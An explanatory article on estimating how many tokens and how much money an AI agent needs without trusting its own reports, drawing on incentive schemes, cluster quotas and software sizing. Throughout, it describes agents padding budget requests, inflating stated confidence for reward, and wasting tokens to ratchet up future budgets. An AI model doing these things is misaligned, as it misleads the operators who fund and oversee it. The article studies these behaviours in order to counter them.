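# Measuring How Much Compute and Money an AI Agent Needs Without Relying on Its Own Reports

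## What an agent needs, and what counts as outside evidence of it

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools and sometimes other agents. At each step, the model reads and writes text, which providers count and bill in tokens. A token is about three quarters of a word, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). The agent may also spend money, occupy machines or start helper agents. So the operator, the person or organisation that assigns the task, sets a budget, which limits the tokens, money, machine time or helpers the agent may use on the task.

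To set the budget well, the operator has to judge how much the task requires. The agent often knows most about this, but it benefits from giving a high estimate, because a bigger budget makes it less likely to run out halfway and the operator pays for any surplus. The operator therefore needs a way to judge the requirement without taking the agent's word for it.

Suppose an agent processes 2,000 supplier invoices a month for a company. It needs about 10,000 tokens for each invoice, or about 20 million a month, but it asks for 30 million. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A real operator would see only the request and would have to work out how much the agent needs.

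Most of the 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) that the agent uses on a one-page document come from rereading. In the coding agents that Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, the whole conversation so far went back to the model at every step, so the same text was billed many times. Suppose the invoice agent works that way in four steps. It reads 1,500 tokens at the first step (instructions, invoice, supplier record), then 500 more at each step than at the one before, and it writes 250 at every step. That makes 9,000 tokens of reading and 1,000 of writing. With six steps it would use 18,000 tokens, which is 80% more tokens for 50% more steps.

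### What need depends on

An agent needs more compute or money only as long as the resulting improvement to the assigned job is worth more to the operator than it costs. Tokens that would make the work more thorough than the operator cares about do not count as need.

An agent's token needs depend as much on the quality required as on the size of the job. At 10,000 tokens per invoice, 2,000 invoices need 20 million tokens and 2,400 need 24 million. If the operator wants the agent to match every line of every invoice against a purchase order and a delivery note, each invoice might take 15,000 tokens, and a request for 30 million tokens to process 2,000 invoices would be right. An operator who has not set a quality standard cannot tell whether that request is too large.

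How much an agent needs also depends on its model. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults with tests that check the repair. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The models' ranking by token use stayed much the same on the 230 problems that all eight solved, so success at harder problems probably doesn't explain the ranking. Newer models have since replaced these, so the specific gaps are dated, but need probably still depends on the model.

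How much an agent needs also depends on its method. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) describes one step of a coding agent's run that used 1,995 tokens, of which 1,714 were waste, mostly a list of tests that had passed. Replacing the list with a short placeholder cut the step to 259 tokens and kept the failing test, which was the part that mattered. If an agent rereads its history, it saves those tokens again at every later step. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) makes the more general point that the software around a model can change both its performance and efficiency.

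The agent usually chooses the method, but not the job or the quality standard. If need meant whatever the chosen method consumes, an agent could raise its need by working inefficiently. Need is better defined as the compute and money that a competent method would use with the same model, though the operator may not know that amount.

An operator also has to state need separately for each resource. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates an internal budget, mainly the tokens used by the model's own reasoning, from an external budget of money, time and stock that its actions commit. "External" here means outside the model, but the agent still chooses how to spend that budget. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports measurements of agents on question answering, web search and coding in which more processor cores did not always speed the agents up, because the bottleneck varied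 by task and could be memory or disk access. A slow agent may therefore ask for more cores that would not make it faster.

### The test for an outside measure

Operators estimate an agent's need for compute and money from signals, which are observed quantities that bear on the estimate, such as a forecast, a count of subtasks or last month's bill. A signal is an outside measure if, for the same assigned job, its value would be the same no matter what the agent said or did.

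No operator can run the same month twice to find out, so in practice the test means checking who or what produces the number and whether anything the agent does can influence that source. Here are the results for six signals that the invoice agent's operator might have, with the same 2,000 invoices to process in each case.

| Signal | What the agent could do differently | Does the number change? |
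| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's forecast | Write 40 million instead of 30 million | Yes, at once |
| Its subtask count | Add a second and third check to every invoice | Yes |
| Its past use | Spend more this month | Yes, from next month |
| Messages from other agents | Pass on unclear results, so that other agents write back with questions | Yes, for the messages it provoked |
| Customer orders | Nothing, unless it deals with customers | No |
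| The written specification | Nothing, if a human wrote it alone; otherwise, help to draft it | No, or yes if it had a hand in the text |

An agent's own conduct produced its past use, so that figure is not an outside measure of what the agent needs, even though it comes from a bill the provider wrote. The subtask count has a similar problem whenever it includes self-generated subtasks, which the agent rather than the operator added to the plan.

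Customer orders count as outside evidence because they come from people who have never dealt with the agent. More orders lead the company to buy more, which brings more supplier invoices. The invoice count is a little less safe as evidence, because an agent that can write to suppliers could ask them to bill each delivery separately. The extra invoices would be induced demand, meaning requests from others that exist only because of something the agent did. Whether a signal counts as outside evidence therefore depends on the agent's permissions as well as on the signal.

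A signal that the agent cannot alter can still be a poor guide to what the agent needs. The number of days in the month, for example, is nearly useless. Bai and colleagues compared agents' token use on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified with human estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each problem, which no agent can alter. The two rankings agreed only modestly (a Kendall correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order throughout). An operator wants a signal that the agent cannot alter and that tracks need, but many available signals have only one of these properties.

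Australia's national government faces a similar problem when it divides sales tax revenue among the states, partly according to what each would have to spend to provide services of an average standard. If need were measured by a state's own spending, a state could get more money by spending more. The Commonwealth Grants Commission therefore uses "drivers", which are factors beyond a state's control that affect its costs and revenue (*Approach to horizontal fiscal equalisation*, 2025). One of its principles is that a state's policy choices should not directly influence its share.

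The word "directly" makes this weaker than the test above. The Commission measures each state against the average policy of all the states, including that state, so each slightly affects its own result. This is tolerable until one state dominates. The Commission's example is iron ore, where production is so concentrated in Western Australia that the state's own royalty rate largely determines the average. An operator who averages over several agents has the same problem if one of them does most of the work. It therefore seems better to judge how much an agent can influence each signal than to expect a clean division, though the strict test is still the right place to start.

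### Three things that an excess can mean

Even if the operator learns that 20 million tokens would have been enough, the extra 10 million in the request could have had different causes.

The agent may have expected to use 20 million and asked for 30 million anyway. This is padding, which means asking for or forecasting more than the agent expects to need. Or the agent may have expected in good faith to use 30 million and finished with 20 million, which is an honest misjudgement. Or it may have correctly forecast that it would use 30 million but worked inefficiently, because a competent method would have needed only 20 million.

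Fixing padding requires changing what the agent gains by asking for more, while fixing misjudgement requires better information or a better forecaster. Neither remedy makes an inefficient agent more efficient, and a scheme that rewards accurate forecasts would give such an agent the full reward if it correctly predicted how much it would use.

All three are plausible. As evidence for padding, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe simulated teams in which an agent with privileged information omitted, distorted or invented details to improve its own payoff. *The Confidence Game* (2026) tests language models in a game where an agent states its confidence and a user decides whether to delegate the work. In states where the theory predicts that the agent always over-reports, the average rate of over-reporting was about 0.72. These models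 inflated their stated confidence rather than a token budget, so the result shows only that a model can distort a report when doing so benefits it.

Misjudgement is also well documented, but agents usually underestimate what they need. Bai and colleagues asked agents to predict their own token use before starting, and every model tended to guess too low. Lin and colleagues asked agents repeatedly during a task how much more they would need. In all 20 pairings of a model with a test environment, the estimates were too low more often than too high. An operator should therefore be slow to excuse a large request as a typical honest mistake. Still, these agents could not get a larger budget by answering high, so the experiments are a poor guide to what an agent would say if it could.

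The three explanations can also overlap. If an agent pads its request and then spends the surplus on needless checks, the operator cannot distinguish it from a merely inefficient agent by looking at the bill, because in both cases the record shows 30 million requested and 30 million used.

### Metered use and need

Metering establishes how much an agent used, which may be more than it needed to use. Metering is mostly an engineering matter, and it requires no trust in the agent where the operator controls the channel to the model. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), for example, routes every call through a gateway that counts tokens independently of the agent's reports. But a gateway's count of 30 million tokens could be exact even if the agent had used a third of them to reread the same supplier record.

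Repeated runs of the same agent on the same job give the clearest evidence that metered use differs from need. Bai and colleagues gave each model four attempts at every problem. The most expensive attempt cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as much. If metered use were the same as need, what one model needed for one repair would have doubled between attempts. When the researchers ranked the four attempts by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest to the next and then levelled off, while the more expensive attempts contained far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

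Some of the spending above the cheapest attempt may be necessary, because chance partly decides which attempt turns out cheap. An operator who budgeted only for the cheapest run would see many jobs stop unfinished. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* adds that reasoning can stop improving the final result and still not be entirely removable. The repeated file views show that some of the metered total was probably unnecessary, but not how much.

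The operator also cannot easily calculate the right figure in advance. *TokenCast* (2026), which presents a method for forecasting token use while an agent runs, explains that an open-ended agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and that no complete plan exists before it starts. This is a large part of why operators fall back on the agent's forecast or its past bills, the two signals that the agent can most easily influence.

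### When the budget follows the signal

A poor estimate of need does limited damage if the budget is fixed. It can do more damage when the budget adjusts to apparent demand, because anyone who can make demand look higher or lower can then change the budget.

Such arrangements are already common. Google Cloud's *quota adjuster* monitors a customer's use of resources such as processors, graphics chips and requests to AI models. When peak use comes close to the customer's limit, the system requests a higher one, typically by 10–20%. It never requests a lower one. This design is reasonable for preventing outages for customers who pay for what they use, but it would let an agent raise its own budget by using more. If the invoice agent's budget rose by 15% every time its use approached the limit, three rises would take it from 20 million tokens to 30.4 million. The agent could get these increases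 by keeping its use high, without asking for anything or making a false claim.

Usage figures can quickly stop reflecting need when people compete to raise them. In 2026 Amazon tracked token consumption on internal leaderboards, and some employees set AI agents to unnecessary tasks to climb them, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*, which relays the Financial Times. Officially the figures played no part in performance reviews, but one employee said that managers looked at them anyway. Amazon then withdrew one of the rankings, and The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports that the company now tracks AI-written code that proves useful. Amazon still counts tokens to manage its costs, as Mint reports in *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*, and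 token counts are well suited to that purpose. The employees were trying to raise their rank, not their budget, and no agent acted for itself. But they were able to game the rankings even though the token counts were presumably accurate.

There are five main views on how an operator should judge need in these conditions. One is to ask the agent and arrange its rewards so that an accurate request earns the most reward. Another is to size the job from a specification that a human wrote. A third is to count outside demand, such as customer orders, and fund the agent in proportion. A fourth is to compare agents that do the same work and set each one's budget from what the rest use. The fifth is to leave need unmeasured and rely on caps or prices to limit what a large request can cost.

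## Asking the agent and rewarding accurate requests

An agent that has opened the invoices may know, for instance, that a third of this month's are poor scans that it will have to read twice. An operator who ignores the agent's forecast because it might be inflated loses that information. The operator can instead use the forecast and discourage inflation by penalizing the agent for every extra million tokens it requests, and more heavily for running over its request. An agent that needs 20 million tokens then has little reason to ask for 30 million.

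The operator could instead skip the forecast and charge the agent for whatever it uses. Weitzman (1976), in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, considers the same approach for factories and accepts it only where nobody's plans depend on the result. An operator needs a forecast if they reserve capacity in advance, divide a fixed budget among several agents, or have to decide whether the job is worth doing.

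### Requests in computing clusters

People who share computing clusters have requested resources on behalf of their programs for years. At Google, a user who submits a program states a limit on its memory and processor time. The cluster may kill a program that exceeds its memory limit and slow down one that exceeds its processor limit. *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) found that where people set the limits by hand, the slack, or gap between the limit and actual use, averaged 46% of the limit. By the same measure, the invoice agent's request for 30 million tokens on a 20-million-token job has a slack of 33%.

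Google charged users for the resources they requested, whether or not they used them, and counted the requests against a quota. Rzadca and colleagues report that this had only a limited effect on overestimation, because running short usually hurt users far more than a smaller reservation helped them. They therefore consider deliberate overestimation rational. Some of the slack had other causes, since a limit has to cover peak usage and estimates become outdated as programs and traffic change.

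Google largely stopped relying on users' requests. Its Autopilot system sets limits from each program's past use and gives recent readings more weight. Programs under Autopilot had 23% slack, and the number that suffered severely from memory failures was lower by a factor of ten. Replacing the users' numbers reduced both waste and failures, which is evidence against asking, although users mostly chose whether to opt in, so the two groups of programs may have differed in other ways. But many of these programs run for months, which makes their past use a good guide, and they did not adjust their use to influence their limits. An agent has no such record when it starts a new kind of task, and once it has one, it can raise its future limits by spending more.

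### Weitzman's scheme

In 1971 the Soviet Union began to introduce a new bonus system for its enterprises. Managers had been understating what they could produce to get easier targets. Each manager could now choose the target, and the planned bonus rose by β for each unit added to it. Each unit produced above the target added a smaller amount, α, and each unit of shortfall subtracted a larger amount, γ.

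Weitzman worked out what a manager would do under these rules, and he noted in passing that they would also suit a contractor whose costs the government reimburses. The contractor knows the likely cost better than the government does and has a reason to misstate it. An agent that requests tokens is in much the same position. For costs, the scheme gives the agent a starting sum of points and deducts a charge:

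charge = β × request + γ × overspend − α × unspent budget

Suppose α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 5 points per million tokens, and an agent is certain to use 20 million tokens. If it requests 20 million, it loses 40 points. If it requests 30 million, it loses 60 points and gets 10 back for the unspent tokens, a net loss of 50. If it requests 15 million, it loses 30 points for the request and 25 for the overrun, a total of 55. The accurate request loses the fewest points because α is less than β and β is less than γ. If α equaled β, the agent could request too much without losing any extra points. If γ were no greater than β, the agent could request nothing and lose no more points than it would with an accurate request.

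An agent is rarely certain, so consider one that is deciding whether to add another million to its request. The extra million costs β for sure. Let F be the probability that use stays within the request. With probability 1 − F the agent turns out to need the extra million and avoids paying γ, and with probability F it leaves the million unspent and gets α back. Adding to the request is worthwhile as long as γ(1 − F) + αF exceeds β. The agent should stop where the two sides are equal, which gives

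F = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

With the prices above, F is 3/4, so the agent does best by requesting the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the amount it has a 75% chance of staying within. Suppose the invoice agent forecasts that any total between 16 and 24 million tokens is equally likely. Its best request is then 22 million.

| Request (millions) | Charge if it uses 16 million | Charge if it uses 20 million | Charge if it uses 24 million | Average charge over the whole range |
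| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 36 | 40 | 60 | 44 |
| 22 | 38 | 42 | 54 | 43 |
| 24 | 40 | 44 | 48 | 44 |
| 30 | 46 | 50 | 54 | 50 |

The best request is 2 million above the average forecast, but the operator can interpret it because the operator chose the prices. An operator who wants the median instead can space the prices evenly. The Soviet rules required γ to be at least 30% above β and α at least 30% below it, and at those minimums the formula gives the median. A cautious agent will ask for somewhat more than the formula says. Weitzman shows that an operator who doesn't know how cautious the agent is can use the formula only as a lower bound on F.

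Weitzman recommends setting the prices in proportion to the real costs. For tokens, β would reflect the cost of reserving a million in advance, γ the cost of running a million short, and α what the operator saves when a reserved million is returned late. Google's charges fit the same formula with α at zero, because users paid for the full reservation whatever they used. If running short cost a team 20 times as much as reserving, its best request was the 95th percentile of its forecast. Some of those large reservations may therefore have been the right response to the prices users faced.

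The scheme rewards low usage as well as accuracy. An agent that correctly forecasts 30 million loses 60 points, while one that correctly forecasts 20 million loses 40, so a wasteful agent has a reason to look for a more efficient method. Unfortunately, it can also reduce its usage by skipping part of the work. Every million left unused earns a point, including a million saved by not checking the invoices. Weitzman's model assumes a fixed mix of products, and an operator similarly has to fix the quality standard.

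### When the budget itself is worth having

The formula assumes that the agent cares only about the points. But it may also value a bigger budget, for example because it can then take on other work. Suppose each million tokens of budget is worth w points to the agent, whether it uses them or not. The same reasoning then gives F = (γ − β + w) / (γ − α). With w at 0.5, the invoice agent's best request rises from 22 to 23 million. With w at 1, it rises to 24 million, the most the agent could need. If w is above 1, the agent always gains by requesting more, because each surplus million loses the agent 2 points, earns back 1 and is worth more than 1 to hold.

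Raising all three prices helps. If they are ten times as high and w is still 1, the best request falls back to about 22.2 million. In the simple model only the ratios between the prices matter, but here the prices also have to be large compared with whatever else the agent gains from a bigger budget. The operator may not know how large that gain is.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, point out that an agent supplied by an outside vendor that bills by the token has an incentive to be verbose and to overthink simple problems. Under Weitzman's scheme, a vendor that earns more than α per million tokens would use up any surplus rather than return it. Sreenivas and Larson propose paying the agent a share of the value of its output and having it pay for its own tokens, so the operator needs neither a forecast nor a view of its token use. However, the agent stops too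 early because it receives only part of the benefit of further work. In their basic model with one language model available, if a 4% share is just enough to get the agent to start, the operator's best offer is 20%. The output then reaches 80% of the language model's quality ceiling, compared with 96% if the agent kept all the value.

### Whether a reward moves an AI agent

All of these schemes assume that the agent responds to the reward. This is reasonable for a factory manager who wants a bonus, but less obviously so for a language model that reads in its instructions that it will lose 2 points per million tokens requested.

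*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how different payoffs affect the confidence that models report. The researchers ran 200 web-search queries with six agents built on three models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro). In each round, the two agents that stated the highest confidence in their material were selected. The researchers held each agent's material and initial confidence fixed, then asked for a final confidence between 0 and 1 under several payoff rules. Rewarding agents for being selected raised stated confidence by 0.218 compared with simply asking again, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection.

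The researchers then added a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. When nothing else is at stake, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. Adding the score cut the inflation to 0.070, but 51.6% of the eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. Exaggerating by 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.01 on average, while being selected brings the same benefit however narrowly the agent clears the cutoff. An operator who funds only the few agents that claim the greatest need gives agents the same incentive to exaggerate.

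The remedy is to subtract the benefit of selection from the agent's payoff, so that only the score is left. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report, and the model chose which one to submit. The average gap between reported and initial confidence was 0.325 when the rules applied only the score and 0.007 when they also subtracted the benefit. The share of agents that crossed the cutoff fell from 75.3% to 2.1%. Another version, which also subtracted the loss each agent's selection caused the others, reduced that share to 0.8%.

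These models did respond to payoffs that existed only as text, which is encouraging for using Weitzman's scheme. But the calculator seems to have made a flawed rule worse. The score alone left an average gap of 0.325 with the calculator and 0.225 without it. The calculator runs also showed each agent its competitors' reports, so the calculator may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests that an agent that is better at working out its payoffs will exploit a scheme with badly set payoffs more fully. The models were also reporting confidence rather than requesting tokens, and they were tested on the corrected rules only with the calculator. It is still unknown whether an unaided agent would find the 75th percentile of its own token forecast. It would also need a sound forecast, and agents asked to predict their own token use tend to guess low.

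A developer who can train the agent is probably in a better position than an operator who can only describe the points to it. In Sreenivas and Larson's simulations, the operator and the agent were both simple learning programs that tried different options and came to favour those that earned more reward. They settled close to the contract and response that the theory predicts. These programs are built to pursue reward, so the result is weak evidence about a model that is only told about a reward. But it gives some reason to expect that an agent trained with the charge built into its reward would learn to make the request with the lowest charge.

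### The ratchet effect

Weitzman's formula covers a single period. In practice, planners also used this year's performance to set next year's target, so a manager who did very well could expect a harder one. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and managers responded by holding back output. The equivalent for an agent with a token budget is using tokens it doesn't need.

Suppose the operator sets each month's starting sum at 2 points for every million tokens the agent used the month before. In an easy month, the agent requests 22 million tokens and needs only 16 million. If it returns the other 6 million, it earns 6 points. If it first uses 4 million of them on pointless checks, it earns only 2 points, but its next starting sum is 40 instead of 32, so it gives up 4 points now for 8 next month. Any agent that values next month's points more than half as much as this month's will gain from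 the waste. This threshold of one half is α/β, which must be below 1 for the scheme to work at all, so a sufficiently patient agent will always gain from waste when the starting sum follows past use one for one.

The Soviet rules addressed the ratchet problem by fixing the targets and coefficients for a whole five-year plan. Weitzman thought the longer delay made the problem considerably less acute without removing it, and he left the problem out of his formal analysis because the mathematics was so messy. Snowberger (1977), in a comment under the same title, began that analysis with a two-period model. It is harder to say how much the ratchet mattered in practice. Grigoriadis blames it for the scheme's failure in university lecture slides on the model, but slides are weak evidence for a claim about a whole economy.

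An operator has some options that the Soviet planners lacked. The ratchet works only on an agent that carries something from one month to the next, such as a memory, a training signal or an owner who collects the points. An agent that starts afresh each month has no reason to protect a future budget. The operator could also adjust the next month's starting sum by only a quarter of any change in use, and for that month only. An agent that wasted the 4 million would then lose 4 points now and gain only 2 later. It would be best to tie the starting sum to something that the agent's spending cannot change, such as the number of invoices.

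### Checks and caps in place of charges

Where charges are impractical or the agent ignores them, the operator can spend resources checking whether a request is justified, which economists call costly verification. Suppose the operator automatically grants any request up to 22 million tokens and checks anything larger by having a different agent process 50 of the invoices. At 10,000 tokens per invoice, the check uses 500,000 tokens. If the sample doesn't support the request, the agent gets only the number of tokens the sample implies it needs.

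An agent that needs 20 million will now ask for 22 million, because a larger request would trigger a check, which it would fail. Padding falls from 10 million to 2 million, and in an ordinary month the operator checks nothing. An agent that needs 30 million can ask for that much and pass the check. Lowering the threshold to 20 million would remove the remaining padding, but the operator would have to pay for a check whenever the invoices were slightly harder than usual.

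Random checks also save money, but the penalty has to grow as the checks become rarer. If padding is worth 10 points to the agent and the operator checks one month in five, the penalty for failing a check must exceed 50 points. Zhou and colleagues apply the same principle to their scores. They check each outcome with a fixed probability and divide the resulting points by that probability, which keeps the average score the same but makes individual scores vary more. When they checked one outcome in ten, the variance of the scores was 15 times as high as under full checking in one test environment and 30 times as high in the other, and in more than half of the rounds they made no checks. This would not affect an agent that only maximizes its average score, but one that learns from its scores would get a much noisier signal.

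Operators who neither charge nor check often cut every request. This is one of the worst responses, because an agent that expects to receive two thirds of what it asks for will ask for 30 million to get 20 million. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) works out which rules avoid this when a planner serves agents one after another from a limited stock and no money changes hands. It proves that honest reporting is best for the agent only if the planner in effect fixes a list of possible amounts in advance and gives each agent the amount on the list that best suits its stated need. The simplest such rule is to grant requests in full up to a cap.

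They also simulated 1,440 scenarios with three agents each and scored the planner on fairness, based on the share of need that the worst-served agent could expect to have met. When the stock was 40% of expected need, a naive planner, who wrongly assumed that reports were honest, lost 36.4 percentage points on average. Honest-reporting rules recovered only part of such losses. When agents lost little from having a surplus, the rules' average gain over the naive planner across all stock levels ranged from 12.0 points when needs varied least to 7.9 when they varied most.

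The agents in this model were formulas rather than language models, and they were worse off if they received more than they needed, as a food bank might be with a delivery that will spoil. Surplus tokens don't spoil, so an agent that isn't harmed by a surplus loses nothing by asking for the cap every month, and the operator then learns nothing about its need from the request. The operator would have to make a surplus undesirable, which Weitzman's charge for unneeded budget does.

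### What the operator still has to supply

Even a well-designed charge for requests works only if the agent cannot control the facts the charge depends on, including the measured amount of use. The charge compares the request with use, so an agent that can understate its use, or have a helper do some of the work on another account, can request little and appear to stay within it. A gateway that counts every call to the model solves this only if the helpers' calls go through it too.

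Even a trusted count doesn't show that the work was necessary. If the invoice agent adds a third check to every invoice and correctly forecasts 30 million tokens, it loses 20 points more than it would for 20 million, but it may accept that loss if the operator also rates it on the number of errors it finds.

The starting sum has the same problem. If it stays at 60 points regardless of volume, the agent loses points in a month with 2,400 invoices through no fault of its own. If it rises with the workload the agent reports, the agent can inflate that report instead of the request. To set the sum fairly, the operator needs to get the number of invoices and the list of required checks from someone other than the agent.

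## Sizing the job from a human-written specification

The suppliers determine the number of invoices, but the operator has to decide which checks are required. If the operator lists those checks before the agent starts, the list becomes part of a specification, a written statement of what the task must achieve and how someone will confirm that it is complete. The operator can then work out the size of the job from the specification and set the budget accordingly.

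If the operator finishes the specification before the job starts, nothing the agent does during the job can change the size, even if it adds a third check to every invoice. The specification also records what the operator wants, so checks that nobody asked for aren't counted, as long as the agent didn't help write it.

### Counting what the software must do

Managers of human programmers once measured the size of software mainly in lines of code, although a programmer can write more lines to do the same thing. Allan Albrecht of IBM published an alternative, function points, in 1979. According to InformIT's *Function Points*, he sized a program by the transactions it exchanges with the outside world and the databases it uses. He counted users' inputs, inquiries and outputs, and the master files behind them. Lecture slides by yegor256, also titled *Function Points*, quote Albrecht as explaining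 that these are the outward signs of any application and together cover all its functions. Albrecht added 5% where the inputs, outputs or files were unusually complicated, and IBM introduced complexity levels for individual items in 1984.

The COSMIC method, an international standard (ISO/IEC 19761), uses a simpler unit. A measurer first divides the requirements into functional processes, each triggered by an event outside the software, such as the arrival of an invoice. The measurer then lists the data movements each process needs. COSMIC (2020) defines four kinds. An Entry brings data in from a user, an Exit sends data out to a user, a Read fetches data from storage and a Write puts data into storage. Each movement carries one data group, the facts that describe a single thing, such as a supplier. Every movement counts as one COSMIC function point.

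Suppose the company asks a coding agent to add a feature to its invoice system. When an invoice arrives, the system must look up the supplier and the purchase order, store the invoice, and show the clerk the amount to pay, or an error message if a record is missing.

| What the requirement calls for | Data group | Movement | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The invoice arrives | Invoice | Entry | 1 |
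| Look up the supplier | Supplier | Read | 1 |
| Look up the purchase order | Purchase order | Read | 1 |
| Store the invoice | Invoice | Write | 1 |
| Show the amount to pay | Payment | Exit | 1 |
| Show an error message | Message | Exit | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 |

The total is six whether a person or an agent builds the feature, no matter how many files they edit. For a change to existing software, the measurer counts the movements that the change adds, modifies or deletes.

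The operator sets the budget by multiplying the feature's size by the number of tokens past work used per unit of size. *Toward an effort estimation model for software projects integrating risk* (2015) describes the same step for human teams, multiplying functional size by a productivity factor to get effort in person-hours. Suppose five earlier features totaled 50 points and used 20 million tokens, or 400,000 tokens per point. The new feature, at 6 points, would get 2.4 million tokens. If the agent requests 5 million, the operator has a reason to question the request.

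The calculation is slightly different for an agent that processes invoices rather than building software. COSMIC counts types of movement, not how often they occur, so the feature has six points whether it handles 2,000 invoices or 2 million. The operator can instead count the movements each invoice requires and multiply by the number of invoices. Receiving the invoice, reading the supplier record, storing the result and reporting it are four movements, which at 2,500 tokens each come to the earlier figure of 10,000 tokens per invoice. If the agent also has to read the purchase order and the delivery note, there are six movements, and the resulting 15,000 tokens per invoice would justify its request for 30 million.

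### Sizing a job in human hours

Some jobs hardly change the movement of data. A programmer may spend a day finding a fault and then fix it by changing one line. For jobs like these, the operator can instead ask how long a skilled person would need.

An easy way to size a job is to ask an expert how long it would take. In SWE-bench Verified, experts put each repair into one of four time bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. These are estimates, since nobody timed a developer making the repairs.

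METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also times people doing the work. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks. For each task, METR averages the times of the people who succeeded.

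Few long tasks have measured human times. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Measuring is expensive, since timing several professionals on a week-long task means paying each of them for a week. METR has since added still longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The lengths of these tasks are again estimates, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review. So for the jobs with the largest budgets, where a good measure would be most valuable, the human time is usually an informed guess.

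### Human effort and an agent's costs

The main objection to this approach is that the size of a job for a person may have little to do with how much compute and money a model needs to do it. A developer may need a day to learn an unfamiliar program that a model can read in minutes, but the model might then use millions of tokens on a test environment problem that the developer would fix immediately. METR cautions that its human times measure how difficult a task is, not how long an AI takes to do it, and says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

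Evidence from SWE-bench Verified supports the objection. Besides the modest rank correlation of 0.32 already mentioned, Bai and colleagues found that token use overlapped across all the time bands, so some problems in the shortest band took more tokens than some in the longest. *SHERLOC* (2026) studied how a Qwen3 model searches for the code responsible for a fault and reported correlations below 0.3 with the difficulty labels. The ambiguity of the fault report and the layout of the program also affected how much the model reasoned.

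Even a weak relationship is useful. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) examined runs by agents built on six models and found that most kinds of activity, including reading, analysis, testing and editing, increased with the difficulty label. The labels are also coarse, since a 70-minute repair and a four-hour one fall into the same band, so finer estimates might work better.

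Weak prediction also matters less when one budget covers many tasks. Suppose the standard deviation of cost among tasks of the same size is as large as the average cost. A budget for one task is little better than a guess. But if the costs are independent, the average cost of 100 such tasks has a standard error of only 10%. So sizing from a specification seems much better suited to budgeting a month's work than a single repair. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the tasks share, though, such as a wrong cost per unit.

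### Calibrating the conversion

Defenders of sizing can accept most of the objection. They only need a particular model to use a fairly stable amount of compute and money per point or human hour on a particular kind of work, even if that amount differs between models. The operator can measure it on past tasks.

El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, proposes a way to do it for software agents. In the simplest version, the estimated tokens are the number of function points times a constant, and each combination of agent, model and type of project has its own constant. The operator finds the constant in four steps:

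1. Run a pilot with at least three tasks for each kind of work at each level of complexity.
2. Work out the average token use for each combination, and how widely it varies.
3. Record how often reviewers reject the output, how many retries follow, and how token use grows as the agent's history gets longer.
4. Divide the pilot's basic token use by the total size of its tasks.

The full scheme covers ten kinds of work at three levels of complexity and needs at least three pilot tasks for each combination, or 90 in total. El-Ramly suggests that an organisation with little data could merge the combinations into five to eight groups, which would need 15 to 24 tasks. An average of only three tasks is imprecise, though, with a standard error of 58% if the standard deviation equals the average, as in the example above. El-Ramly left the constants blank and has not tested the model on real projects,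 so there is no evidence yet of how accurate its budgets would be.

The closest evidence is an experiment by Alaswad and colleagues, cited by El-Ramly, in which 22 developers completed 110 tasks with the help of language models. Story points, the relative sizes that software teams assign to pieces of work in advance, explained 72% of the variation in the developers' effort. But the experiment did not measure how many tokens the models used.

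El-Ramly accounts for retries by multiplying the basic estimate by 1 + r × n, where r is the share of outputs that reviewers reject and n is the average number of further attempts after a rejection. If reviewers reject 30% of outputs and each rejection leads to an average of 1.5 more attempts, the factor is 1.45, and the estimate for the new feature rises from 2.4 million tokens to about 3.5 million. This adjustment is correct only if the figure of 400,000 tokens per point covers first attempts alone. If the operator took that figure from complete bills, it already includes retries, and the factor would count them twice.

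A single conversion rate may also be inaccurate, because token use may not rise in proportion to human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to see how the time a task takes a human relates to its difficulty for an AI. Difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian measured the chance of success rather than token use, but an operator who applies the same rate to every human hour should check whether token use follows a similar pattern.

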